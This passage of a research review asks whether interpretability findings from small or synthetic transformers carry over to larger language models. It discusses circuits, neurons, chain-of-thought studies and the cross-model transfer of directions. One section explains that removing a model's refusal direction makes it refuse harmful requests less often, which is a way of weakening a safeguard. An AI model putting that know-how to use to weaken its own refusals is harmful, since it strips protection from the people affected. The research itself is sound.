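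Yadlowsky and colleagues drew the functions from known families. A *dense* linear function depended on all 20 numbers in the input, and a *sparse* one on only two of them. Other families were sine waves and small neural networks. When they trained a transformer on an even mixture of dense and sparse functions, it used the examples in the prompt to identify the kind of function, then predicted almost as well as a transformer trained on that kind alone. The test functions had newly drawn coefficients, so the transformer was generalising to functions it had never seen, but always within families it had been trained on.

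Outside those families it did much worse. A network trained on straight lines and sine waves could continue either, but not a weighted sum of the two:

$f(x) = w \cdot \text{line}(x) + (1-w) \cdot \text{wave}(x)$

The predictions were reasonable when $w$ was close to 0 or 1, where the sum resembled a familiar function, but erratic in between. The researchers also tested waves of unusual frequency. Frequencies in training averaged 1, and only about 100 of a billion training examples had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. The network handled fairly rare frequencies well but failed on those far outside the usual range.

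These failures are less surprising in view of what the training rewarded. The network learned to minimise squared error, and the best possible prediction by that standard is an average over the functions that could have produced the examples. For a mixture of lines and waves, this is

$\hat{y} = P(\text{line}) \, \hat{y}_{\text{line}} + P(\text{wave}) \, \hat{y}_{\text{wave}}$

where each probability takes account of the examples in the prompt. Nothing in this formula allows for a function that is partly a line and partly a wave, because training never included one. A perfect learner of that training mixture would therefore have no reason to predict the sum correctly. The experiment shows that this network didn't acquire a more general habit of combining functions. It doesn't show that a transformer trained on combinations of many kinds would fail to acquire one.

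Yadlowsky and colleagues conclude in their abstract that in-context learning "may be more closely tied" to the coverage of the training data than to any built-in capacity to generalise. They use the broad phrase "high-capacity sequence models", but limit the claim with the word "may". They also call it an important open question whether their observations carry over to natural language. To make their setup more like language, they divided the numbers into ranges and treated each range as a token, but the resulting model failed to learn. They add that in language it is less clear what counts as a family of tasks, or as a combination of two families.

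The public took the result to mean that transformers can't generalise beyond their training data. This interpretation leaves out the uncertainty and the numerical setting, and it makes "training data" ambiguous. If the phrase means the particular functions used in training, the claim is false even for this network. If it means the families those functions came from, the claim is fairly accurate for this network, but applying it to a language model requires some way of identifying the families in its training text. A model trained on a large part of the web may have a similar limit that its users seldom reach, or no such limit.

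### Chain of thought in a network trained on letters

*Chain of thought* is the practice of having a model write out intermediate steps before it answers. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether these steps reflect a general procedure or imitate patterns in the training data. In the first version of the paper, the main network had four layers and represented each token with only 32 numbers. A later version gives 68,000 parameters for a network of this design. Outside estimates are higher, perhaps because the vocabulary is counted differently. The first version describes a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, which at 32 numbers each would require 320,000 parameters alone.

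The network worked on strings of four letters, of which there are 456,976. It learned two operations. *Rotation* replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, which would turn APPLE into NCCYR. *Shifting* moves each letter one place to the right and the last letter to the front, which would turn APPLE into EAPPL. Most problems required two operations in a row, and the network had to write out the result of the first before giving the answer. Zhao and colleagues could withhold a pair of operations from training and test the network on it.

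| Pairs in training | Pair tested | Intermediate step correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate, rotate | Rotate, rotate | 100% | 100% |
| The three other pairs | Rotate, rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
| One of each | The same two in reverse order | 0% | 100% |

The second and third rows are the most informative part of the study because they show that correct steps and correct answers don't always occur together. In the second row, the network rotated the letters correctly once but then usually shifted them instead of rotating them again, which gave a wrong answer. Every training problem that began with a rotation had ended with a shift, so a rule such as "after a rotation, shift" fitted the training data as well as the intended rule did. In the third row, the network carried out the operations in the order it knew instead of the order the problem asked for. The answer was still right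 because rotating and shifting give the same result in either order.

Changes in length had similar effects. Trained only on four-letter strings, the network got no string of two, three, five or six letters right, and often added or dropped letters to reach the familiar length. After training on problems with two operations, it failed on problems with one or three. Zhao and colleagues also changed the format of the question by inserting, deleting or replacing tokens, and insertions did the most damage. The network quickly learned a new pair of operations after further training on about 0.015% of the withheld data, but they regarded this as a patch and not as real generalisation.

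Their abstract calls chain-of-thought reasoning "a brittle mirage that vanishes when it is pushed beyond training distributions", but doesn't mention network size or letter puzzles. Later they acknowledge training their models from scratch, but assert that the principles are "extensible to large-scale pre-trained models". The paper's first version included no experiment on a pre-trained model to support this. It repeated one test on networks of other sizes, but those had also been trained only on letters.

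### How readers responded

Press coverage widened the claim further. The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic* opens by saying that the study questions whether large language models can "think" like humans. It explains the letter puzzles clearly and mentions that the researchers trained a model from scratch, but not how small the model was. After describing the experiments, it quotes the paper as saying that "these findings suggest" that language models only simulate reasoning. In the paper, that sentence summarises earlier studies by other researchers, but a reader of the article would naturally take it as a conclusion from the letter puzzles.

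The Decoder also tried one of the paper's examples on newer models. Zhao and colleagues had quoted a Gemini model that correctly identified 1776 as a leap year but then concluded that it was a normal year. GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro both answered the question correctly. This is only one question, but unlike the letter puzzles, it tests the kind of model named in the headline.

Critics mostly objected to generalising from the small network to large models. A commenter in a forum thread, *Is chain of thought reasoning of LLMs a mirage*, liked the experimental design but compared this to generalising from fruit flies to people. The blogger Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, also objected to the task. Models that reason in ordinary language often abandon one approach and try another, with phrases such as "wait, what if we tried". A letter puzzle has one fixed procedure,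 so the network couldn't do this. Goedecke also complained that the paper compares models with an ideal reasoner, when people make many of the same mistakes outside their own fields.

The objection about the task seems the most damaging, because it would still apply if the model were larger. The comparison with people is relevant to whether the behaviour should be called reasoning, but not to whether the result holds in larger models. Goedecke also makes some untested generalisations, including that reasoning probably requires language and that models before late 2024 weren't capable enough to reason. But a critic can show that the evidence for a broad claim is inadequate without having evidence for the opposite claim.

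Zhao and colleagues' paper has since appeared in the Findings of ACL 2026, and a revised version responds to part of the criticism. It reports the same pattern in networks of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch, and adds two models pretrained on text, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-14B, which the researchers trained further on the puzzles. Both scored 100% on the familiar kind of problem. They scored 8.52% and 0.01% on new combinations of known operations, and almost zero on problems with one or three operations.

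This is stronger evidence than the first version had, and it makes small size an unlikely explanation for the failures, but it doesn't establish how these models reason in normal use. The further training ran for 24,000 steps of 128 examples, or about three million examples in a narrow format, and may have taught the models to stick to that format. Giving the original models the same puzzles in plain English would test this. If they could apply a single rotation to a string before the further training but not afterwards, the training would have caused the failure.

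The format results also need care, because noise that replaces or deletes a letter in the question may remove information needed for the answer. A two-operation question has six essential tokens, four letters and two operations. If each has a 5% chance of being lost, all six survive with probability $0.95^6$, or about 74%, so even a perfect solver would fail on roughly a quarter of the questions. With 5% noise, the two models scored 32.3% and 9.96%. If the noise was of this kind, lost information could explain some of the drop but not all of it. Inserting noise would be a fairer test of sensitivity to format because it leaves the original letters in place.

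### What control over the data can support

Despite these problems, researchers have a good reason to train models on artificial data, because they know exactly what the model has seen and what the right answer is. Li and colleagues could compare Othello-GPT's internal values with the true board after every move, and Zhao and colleagues could be sure that a pair of operations was new to their network. It is hard to establish that any puzzle is new to a model trained on much of the web, and there may be no agreed description of the "world" behind a text to compare a probe's output with.

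This control supports causal claims about the networks in the experiment. If two networks differ only in whether a pair of operations appeared in training, the difference in their performance is due to that pair. Control also supports counterexamples to general claims. One Othello network refutes the view that training on sequences can never produce a representation of the state underlying them, and the letter network refutes the view that a transformer's written steps always lead to its answer. But even with controlled training data, a single network can't establish that all language models represent the world or that none can reason.

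Networks trained on synthetic tasks can also provide counterexamples to conclusions drawn from other such networks. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers, again with only 32 numbers per token, to close brackets in the right order. The training sequences used 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The networks were almost perfect on unseen arrangements of brackets, and about 75% accurate on sequences nested more deeply than those in training. Random guessing among the 20 closing brackets would be right 5% of the time. So even a very small transformer can sometimes generalise well beyond its training data, depending on the task and the data.

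Friedman and colleagues trained small networks on bracket sequences mainly to test a method, for which known ground truth is especially useful. Researchers often simplify a network's internal values before interpreting them. When the team kept only four dimensions of the values that determine where the second layer attends, the simplified network still made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket arrangements. On new arrangements, the two diverged considerably. A researcher who had checked the simplification only on familiar data would have wrongly expected the original network to fail on the new arrangements. The team then found similar gaps in larger models trained on computer code. The bracket networks are enough to show that a simplification can mislead in this way, but researchers would have to study large language models to learn how often this happens in them.

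## Direct tests of the same mechanism across sizes, families and training runs

Researchers can test whether a mechanism carries over from one model to another by looking for it in both. The least demanding test compares models that have the same design and training data but different random seeds. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) began with this test in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* because they assumed that a new seed was the smallest possible change, so the similarity between such models would be a rough upper limit on the similarity after larger changes. Other researchers have changed the model's size, the prompts or the model family.

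### Retraining with another seed

Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, retrained five of the smaller Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine new seeds each. Every run used the same collection of about 300 billion tokens. Including the original run, each size now has ten instances, and the team released 154 checkpoints (saved copies from different points in training) for each instance.

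Trott used nine seeds at each of four sizes to study heads that attend to the previous token, or *1-back heads*. For a sentence of $n$ tokens, a head's score is

$R_h = \dfrac{1}{n-1} \sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i, i-1)$

where $A_h(i, i-1)$ is the share of attention that head $h$, acting at token $i$, gives to the token before it. A score of 0.8 means that the head gives 80% of its attention to the preceding token on average. Trott ran each model on ten English stories at 16 checkpoints and recorded the highest score any of its heads reached.

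In every model, this score began to climb after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. The curves correlated at 0.99 on average between models of the same size trained from different seeds, and at 0.95 between models of different sizes. In larger models, the score began to climb slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak.

These correlations are good evidence that 1-back heads appear at about the same stage of training in these models, but they don't show that the heads develop in the same way in detail. Correlation doesn't depend on height, so two curves can correlate perfectly even if one peaks twice as high as the other. When curves stay low and then jump, the correlation can also be high even if the jumps happen at different times. For example, if one model's score is 0 at the first 11 of 16 checkpoints and 1 at the last five, and another model's score jumps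 one checkpoint later, the two curves still correlate at 0.86. Twelve of the 16 checkpoints also fall within the first 1,000 of 143,000 steps, so the study provides little information about later changes.

The heads' positions were less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter model, the strongest ones formed in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others. Across sizes, 1-back attention tended somewhat to peak in the middle layers. Trott didn't ablate the heads, so their function remains untested.

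Van der Wal and colleagues also found that models of different sizes developed similarly during training. They trained probes to predict seven properties of text, such as parts of speech and sentiment, from the models' internal representations. The probes' accuracy curves over training correlated at 0.99 on average across sizes. A measure of how quickly the representations changed correlated at 0.94.

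But the finished models often gave different answers to the same multiple-choice questions. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

$\kappa = \dfrac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$

Here $p_o$ is how often two models agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. Kappa settled at around 0.5. If the questions have four options and the models choose each equally often, $p_e$ is 25%, so two runs agree on about 62% of the questions. Two runs can therefore develop on the same schedule and have similar average accuracy, but answer many individual questions differently.

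Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters were outliers, with loss spikes during training and unusually low final accuracy. A researcher who had only one of these two runs might have mistaken its peculiarities for general properties of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. Nothing similar happened at the smaller sizes, so training ten seeds of a smaller model would not have revealed the problem.

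Gurnee and colleagues looked at finer detail. A *neuron* is a single unit of a feed-forward network, and it becomes active on some inputs and not others. The team took five GPT-2 medium models (about 0.35 billion parameters) that differed only in their seeds, ran them on 100 million tokens, and compared every neuron in one model with every neuron in the other four. GPT-2 medium has 98,304 neurons, so the best match among so many could be fairly close by luck. To allow for this, the researchers randomly mixed the neurons within each layer of the other model and subtracted the best match they found there:

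$\varrho_i = \dfrac{1}{4} \sum_{m} \left( \max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_j \bar{\rho}_{i,j}^{m} \right)$

where $\rho_{i,j}^{m}$ is the correlation between neuron $i$ and neuron $j$ of model $m$, and $\bar{\rho}_{i,j}^{m}$ is the same quantity after mixing. They called a neuron universal if $\varrho_i$ was above 0.5. Only 1.23% of neurons qualified in GPT-2 medium, 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model.

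Gurnee and colleagues admit that no principled threshold exists, and the count also depends on how the comparisons are combined. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) compares a reference model with each of four others separately, which gives four sets of universal neurons instead of one. Still, at this threshold at least 95% of neurons had no close counterpart, even though the models differed only in their seed.

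The universal neurons were usually easy to interpret. Some responded to words beginning with a certain letter, others to a comma in the previous token or to medical text. The closest matches to these neurons were usually at a similar depth in the other models. Neurons that were not universal may still contribute to shared mechanisms, because two networks can hold the same information in different combinations of neurons. Gurnee and colleagues took their result as further evidence that a single neuron is the wrong unit for explaining most behaviour.

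A looser description carried over much better. In GPT-2 medium, neurons that raise the scores of a set of related tokens, such as years, become increasingly common after about the halfway point. Close to the output, neurons that lower the scores of such sets outnumber them. This pattern appeared in all five seeds and was largely the same in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The evidence comes from the neurons' parameters, which indicate how each neuron would affect the output when active.

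Gurnee and colleagues suggest that universal neurons might become rarer as models grow, which would explain why GPT-2 small had more than GPT-2 medium. But the Pythia model, which is close to GPT-2 small in size, had about as few as GPT-2 medium, so size can't be the whole explanation.

### Following a circuit to larger sizes

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits through training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. A claim about a model family needs this kind of test. They used four tasks that researchers had already studied, including the indirect-object task with Mary and John and a task that involves completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

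Tigges and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much corrupting each connection would change the loss, because patching every connection in every checkpoint would have taken too long. They then searched for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance on the task. Gradient estimates take much less compute than patching but are less accurate.

On the indirect-object task, name mover heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training in models of different sizes, as performance improved or just before. Some heads later lost their roles. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. A head that produced the next item in a sequence, such as Friday after Thursday, also lost this role late in training, just as another head took it up. The model's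 performance stayed stable throughout.

Tigges and colleagues tested whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads by dividing it into three steps and measuring how much each one depended on heads of the expected kinds. For example, if ablating everything that feeds into the name movers reduced the margin between the names by 2 points, and ablating just the S-inhibition heads reduced it by 1.2, that step would score 60%. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the output. They stayed steady during training and were also high in the larger models. The 70-million-parameter model was not part of this comparison because it never learned the task.

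This is good evidence that the main steps persist in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. But a score of 50% means that other heads account for half of the effect. The researchers were checking for steps they already knew, so they might not have recognised a second method that produced the rest.

The circuits also differed between sizes and families. The 160-million-parameter circuit had no duplicate token heads, although the larger models' circuits did, and larger models' circuits tended to have more components. Copy suppression heads, which lower the score of a word that has already occurred and that the model is about to repeat, had opposite effects on performance in GPT-2 small and Pythia. In GPT-2 small, these heads are the negative name movers, which reduce performance. In Pythia, Tigges and colleagues found that they improve performance by lowering the score of the wrong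 name. A researcher who assumed that these heads had the same effect in Pythia as in GPT-2 small would have predicted the wrong result for an ablation.

Tigges and colleagues warn that more complex tasks might allow a wider variety of algorithms, and that their results might be specific to Pythia. They left the two largest Pythia models (6.9 and 12 billion parameters) out of the circuit analysis because of the cost. These models learned the indirect-object task about as fast as the 160-million-parameter model, and more slowly than the models in between. Since learning speed doesn't follow a simple trend with size, it is riskier to assume that circuits do.

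### Applying the same methods to a much larger model

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied how Chinchilla picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Chinchilla is a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads. It chose the right letter 68% of the time. Versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters scored 25% and 26%, no better than guessing among four options.

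The mechanism had no counterpart in the smaller Chinchilla models, so the team was testing whether methods from small models would work in a large one. The methods worked. The researchers measured what each component added directly to the scores of the four answer letters, and used this to pick out 32 attention heads and 13 feed-forward layers. When they patched the outputs of these 45 components from one question into another, Chinchilla mostly switched to the letter that was correct for the first question.

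Among the 32 heads were "correct letter" heads, which attend to the letter of the right answer and copy it to the output. Because these heads attend to the letters themselves, Lieberum and colleagues concluded that the model does not attach each letter to the text of its answer and later retrieve it from there, as one might reasonably have guessed by analogy with induction heads in small models.

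Explaining how these heads identify the right letter proved harder. The researchers could reduce the information the heads use to choose between A, B, C and D to three dimensions without loss of performance. They suspected that these dimensions recorded an item's position in the list, in which case the letters themselves should not matter. But when they replaced A to D with random capitals, their simplified version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla did poorly on the task and these heads no longer seemed to contribute. The explanation was therefore partly right for lettered lists and did not extend to numbered ones.

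Chinchilla's size might not explain why it can answer multiple-choice questions. Lieberum and colleagues think smaller models probably failed because such questions were rare in the training data, not because the task is inherently hard. A smaller model trained on more of these questions might learn the task, but it wouldn't necessarily use the same attention heads.

Anthropic also extended *sparse autoencoders* from a one-layer transformer to Claude 3 Sonnet, a larger commercial model of undisclosed size. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal values as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Anthropic's researchers trained new dictionaries for Sonnet, so finding interpretable features in both models is evidence that the method works at both sizes. Showing that the models share particular features would require matching features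 between them.

### Changing the prompts

A circuit can also fail to generalise within a single model. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether GPT-2 small finds the indirect object by discarding the repeated name. They used one set of prompts that repeats both names, for example by adding "Mary was happy" just before John gives away the drink, and another in which "Mary" appears three times. In both sets, a model that discarded every repeated name would have no name left to give as the answer.

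GPT-2 small still tended to give "Mary" the higher score. The table shows how far its score for the right name exceeded its score for the wrong one, on average, next to the same margin for the original circuit running alone.

| Prompt | Full model | Original circuit alone | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" once | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
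| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

A circuit that outperforms its model explains the model poorly. Nainani and colleagues traced the discrepancy to how researchers test circuits, by ablating everything outside them. In the original sentences only "John" is repeated, so the circuit included a connection from the second "John" to the heads that detect duplicates, but none from a second "Mary". On the new prompts, which repeat both names, the ablation therefore kept those heads from detecting the repeated "Mary". The isolated circuit detected only the repeated "John" and answered correctly, while the full model detected both repetitions and was less certain.

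The researchers then looked for the circuits that GPT-2 small uses on the new prompts and found the same 26 heads and no important new ones. Restoring the missing connections from the extra mentions of "Mary" added 10 connections to the original 110 for the first variant and 20 for the second. The enlarged circuits reproduced 77% and 78% of the full model's margin.

So the heads carried over to the new prompts but the description of the algorithm did not. In Pythia, by contrast, individual heads lost their roles during training while the algorithm stayed broadly the same. "The circuit generalises" could therefore refer to the heads or the algorithm, and anyone making the claim needs to specify which. The new circuits also don't explain how the model chooses between two repeated names. The model does better when "Mary" comes first, and one early head attends mostly to whichever name appeared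 first, but Nainani and colleagues left a full account to later work. They tested only GPT-2 small, on two variants of one task.

### Fitting a map between model families

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, covered by far the widest range of models. They studied 11 post-trained models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They mostly transferred *directions* between models rather than comparing circuits. A direction is a pattern in a model's internal values. To find a refusal direction, for example, researchers average these values over harmful requests and subtract the average over harmless ones. Adding the direction to the model's values makes it refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model refuse harmful ones less often.

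Two models store information in different coordinates and often in lists of different lengths, so a direction from one means nothing in the other without a translation. Armstrong and colleagues gave the same prompts to both models and fitted a linear map that predicts the second model's values $y$ from the first model's values $x$:

$y \approx xW + b$

If $\delta$ is the refusal direction in the first model, the carried direction in the second is $\delta W$. The researchers compared its effect with that of the second model's own refusal direction:

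$R = \dfrac{E_{\text{carried}} - E_0}{E_{\text{native}} - E_0}$

where $E_0$ is the result without any intervention. If a model normally refuses no harmless requests, refuses 90% with its own direction and 45% with the carried one, the recovery $R$ is 50%. They did the same with a direction that scores how likely an answer is to be correct, using two sets of multiple-choice questions called TruthfulQA and ARC, and with a probe for positive or negative sentiment.

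| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal, recovery | TruthfulQA, recovery | ARC, recovery | Sentiment, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 77% | 16% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions and prompts from the task | 102% | 98% | 88% | 89.6% |
| Maths problems only | 2% | 15% | −66% | 57.5% |

The models' own sentiment probes averaged 89.5%. The TruthfulQA and sentiment results cover all 110 ordered pairs of models, but the refusal results cover only 100 because Mistral-7B rarely refused harmful requests. Random directions recovered at most 1% of the refusal effect, so the carried direction was not just disrupting the model. Neither size nor family mattered much once the fit included prompts from the task. A direction from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model recovered 101% of the effect in a 70-billion-parameter one.

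What did matter was the choice of prompts for fitting the map. Imagine that both models record how polite a request is, but every prompt used for fitting is equally polite. The fit then contains no information about where the second model records politeness, and the map sends that direction to zero. Armstrong and colleagues used ridge regression, which penalises large entries in $W$ by an amount $\lambda$. If the values for the fitting prompts have a total squared variation of $s$ along one of their main axes, the fit keeps a share

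$\dfrac{s}{s + \lambda}$

of that axis. This is 99% when $s$ is 99 times $\lambda$, and nothing when $s$ is zero. The researchers combined these shares into a *coverage score* for each direction they carried. Refusal directions with a score of at least 0.95 recovered 99% of the effect on average, and those below 0.8 recovered 4%.

The map fitted to ordinary questions recovered only 16% of the ARC effect, even though 600 of those questions came from ARC. The correctness direction is meant for prompts that contain a question followed by a possible answer, but the fitting prompts contained only questions. Prompts on the right subject may therefore be inadequate for fitting a map if they don't put the model in the state in which the direction is used.

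The paper's best results therefore required examining the second model. To fit the map, the researchers had to run that model on relevant prompts and record its internal values. This is the kind of evidence from the target that the extrapolator's circle concerns. With 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests, they could also build a refusal direction directly in the second model, and it worked about as well as the carried one (97% against 103%). They acknowledge that carrying the refusal direction saved no labelling. Carrying the other two directions helped when the second model had no labelled examples.

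Armstrong and colleagues also take the transfer of refusal as a sign that the mechanism corresponds between models. The 102% recovery is weaker evidence for this than it appears. The second model's own refusal direction is the difference between its average values on harmful and harmless requests. If the map predicts those values accurately, the carried direction must be close to that difference, whichever components the model uses to produce it. Two models could therefore pass the test while using quite different circuits to detect harmful requests. The 54% recovery is more informative about what the models share, because its fit used no prompts chosen for being harmful, though it still depends on having run the second model.

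Other attempts to transfer directions between models have had mixed results. Armstrong and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Syed that mapped a direction for misaligned behaviour across four model families and found that random directions changed the models' behaviour about as much as the mapped one. They also say that their own approach has not been tested on circuits or sparse autoencoder features, so their title, which refers to interpretability in general, is broader than their evidence.

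### Which kinds of claim carry over

The studies measured different things, and the table sets out what each one can support.

| Study | What changed | Models | Method | Main result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trott | Seed and size | 36 Pythia instances, 14 to 410 million | Attention to the previous token | Curves correlate at 0.99 within a size, 0.95 across sizes | No interventions |
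| Van der Wal and colleagues | Seed and size | 50 Pythia instances, 14 to 410 million | Probes and test answers | Probe accuracy curves correlate at 0.99 across sizes; kappa about 0.5 between seeds | No circuits |
| Gurnee and colleagues | Mainly seed | GPT-2 small and medium, Pythia 160 million | Matching neurons by activity | 1.2% to 4.2% of neurons universal | Matches single neurons only |
| Tigges and colleagues | Size and stage of training | Pythia, 70 million to 2.8 billion | Circuit search and patching | Steps of one algorithm persist, mostly scoring above 50% | One family, simple tasks |
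| Lieberum and colleagues | Size, for the methods | Chinchilla, 70 billion | Direct effects and patching | 45 components recover most of the performance | No small-model circuit retested |
| Nainani and colleagues | Prompts | GPT-2 small | Patching | All 26 heads reused | One model, two variants |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Family and size | 11 models, 1 to 72 billion | Fitted linear map | 54% or 102% of refusal effect, depending on the fit | Directions, not circuits |

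Claims that a kind of component exists hold fairly well across models if the component is described loosely enough. Trott found heads that attend to the previous token at every model size, and Tigges and colleagues found name mover heads in every Pythia model they examined that could do the indirect-object task. Claims that a component has an exact counterpart in another model hold up badly, as the neuron results show. Even an established type of head can be missing at one size, as duplicate token heads were, or have the opposite effect in another model family.

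The most regular finding was the timing of a component's appearance during training, but nearly all of this evidence comes from the Pythia models, which share their training data. Van der Wal and colleagues also noticed that how fast representations changed roughly followed the learning-rate schedule, which sets how much the parameters are adjusted at each stage. Some of the regularity could therefore come from the training recipe. The recipe is unlikely to be the only cause, because induction heads formed after a similar number of tokens in Anthropic's own models. Knowing when a component forms is also little help in understanding how a finished model works.

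The position of 1-back heads is only approximately the same across Pythia models. A researcher can reasonably look for them in the early or middle layers of a new model, but not in a particular layer.

The least settled question is how much of a behaviour a mechanism explains. Yin and Steinhardt's ablations show that a larger model can contain induction heads without depending on them much for learning from examples. Tigges and colleagues come closest to measuring how much a mechanism explains across sizes, and their scores leave a good deal unexplained. A statement such as "language models find the indirect object by discarding the repeated name" implies that this method accounts for most of models' behaviour on the task, so finding the right heads in each model is not enough to support it.

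Trott, and van der Wal and colleagues, examined dozens of model instances without intervening in them, while Lieberum and colleagues intervened extensively in one. Only two of the seven studies included models with 70 billion parameters or more, and neither checked those models for a circuit found in a small model. Tigges and colleagues followed the indirect-object circuit up to 2.8 billion parameters, about 1/360 the size of a trillion-parameter model.

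Comparisons between seeds stop at an even smaller size, 410 million parameters, because each new seed requires another full training run. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a team that trained ten 7-billion-parameter models from different seeds on 210 billion tokens each but had not released the intermediate checkpoints.

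## Counts of the models studied, and studies of how claims are worded

Few of the direct tests used models with more than a few billion parameters, and a survey of interpretability papers suggests that this is typical. A study of a weak model overgeneralises only if its wording extends a claim beyond the models tested. Researchers have counted broad claims in psychology, in medicine and in papers that evaluate language models, but apparently not in interpretability.

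### A survey of 184 papers

In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) introduced software for experiments on very large models and surveyed earlier research to show the need for it. They started with the 411 works cited in Ferrando and colleagues' 2024 primer on transformer language models. They removed works published before 2019, works without experiments on models, and works that studied only closed models, custom-built models or networks other than transformers. For each of the remaining 184 papers, they identified the largest model studied and looked up its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects with four-option multiple-choice questions, on which guessing scores about 25%.

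In 60.6% of the papers published since February 2023, the model scored below 40%. Better open models were available for much of that period, since Meta released its first LLaMA models that month and stronger ones followed. In 2019 and 2020, the median open model released was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the surveyed papers, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large.

The 60.6% figure comes from the reference list of one review, which is not a random sample of the field. Reviewers tend to cite the papers that introduced a method, and those may use smaller models than later work, so the list may overrepresent small-model studies. Two of the survey's rules have the opposite effect. The survey records only the largest model in each paper, so a paper that did nearly all its work on GPT-2 and repeated one result in a bigger model can count as a study of a capable model. It also excludes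 custom models such as Othello-GPT and the modular-addition transformers, which are among the smallest that interpretability researchers study.

A few models, mostly relatives of BERT, had no published MMLU score, so Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues used the score of the model nearest in size as an estimate. BERT fills in missing words instead of continuing a text, so nobody would normally give it this test. The estimates probably put few papers on the wrong side of the 40% line, because models with a few hundred million parameters generally score close to chance. But a model that scores below 40% isn't always tiny. The 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla that Lieberum and colleagues tested got only 26% on multiple-choice questions.

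The survey is also two years old, with MMLU scores from September 2024, so it can't show whether researchers have since moved to stronger models. The closest newer count, *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), covers only research on what language models know about syntax, with data up to July 2025. BERT accounts for 30% of the results in its database, and the four most studied models (BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and mBERT) for 62%. None of these has more than 1.5 billion parameters. However, the review counts results rather than papers, so a paper with many results on BERT raises BERT's share more than a paper with one. Syntax research also peaked in 2022, when BERT was a more natural choice than it is now, and the review reports that researchers are moving towards a broader selection of models. There seems to be no later count of model capability across all of interpretability.

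### Why researchers choose small models

Memory is the simplest reason. Researchers usually store each parameter in two bytes, so a model with a billion parameters takes up 2 GB before it has processed any text. The figures in the table are for graphics processors with 80 GB of memory each, a common size in research clusters.

| Parameters | Example | Memory for the parameters | Processors needed |
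|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 billion | GPT-2 small | 0.24 GB | 1 |
| 7 billion | Llama 2 7B | 14 GB | 1 |
| 70 billion | Chinchilla | 140 GB | 2 |
| 405 billion | Llama 3.1 405B | 810 GB | 11 |
| 1 trillion | The largest open models of 2026 | 2,000 GB | 25 |

GPT-2 small fits on a laptop. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, laboratories with high-end processors can study models of up to about 70 billion parameters, but larger models need much more engineering. Researchers have to split the model across several machines and adapt their experiment to the split.

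Running time grows faster than memory. Suppose a researcher wants to test every pair of attention heads, to find heads that back each other up. A model with $n$ heads has

$\dfrac{n(n-1)}{2}$

pairs. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and therefore about 10,300 pairs. A 7-billion-parameter model with 1,024 heads has about 524,000, or 51 times as many. Each run also costs roughly 60 times as much, because the model has about 60 times as many parameters. The whole experiment is therefore about 3,000 times as expensive.

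Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching on a batch of 32 sentences like the one about Mary and John. On a machine with four high-end processors, one run took about a third of a second in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads. At that speed, testing all 524,000 pairs of heads would take about two days. Chinchilla has 5,120 heads and 13.1 million pairs, so the same machine would need more than a year if running time grows in proportion to parameters. Researchers can avoid most of this work by testing only the components that look important, as Lieberum and colleagues did, or by estimating effects from gradients, as Tigges and colleagues did. Computing time is therefore a good explanation for the shortage of studies above 70 billion parameters, but a poor one for a well-equipped laboratory's choice of GPT-2 small over a model with 7 billion.

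Developers' secrecy also explains some of the gap between the models in interpretability papers and the leading commercial ones, because outsiders can't download the parameters of GPT-4 or Claude and so can't patch them. But it doesn't explain the tenfold difference in median size, because that comparison is with open models, which anyone can download.

Researchers also sometimes choose a model for its popularity. *Bias Out-of-the-Box* (2021), a study of the jobs that GPT-2 associates with different groups of people, used GPT-2 small because it was the most downloaded version. By May 2021 it had 526,000 downloads from the Hugging Face repository, 70% of the total for the four GPT-2 sizes. This was a sensible way to choose a model whose biases would affect many users, but researchers using the same criterion today would choose different models.

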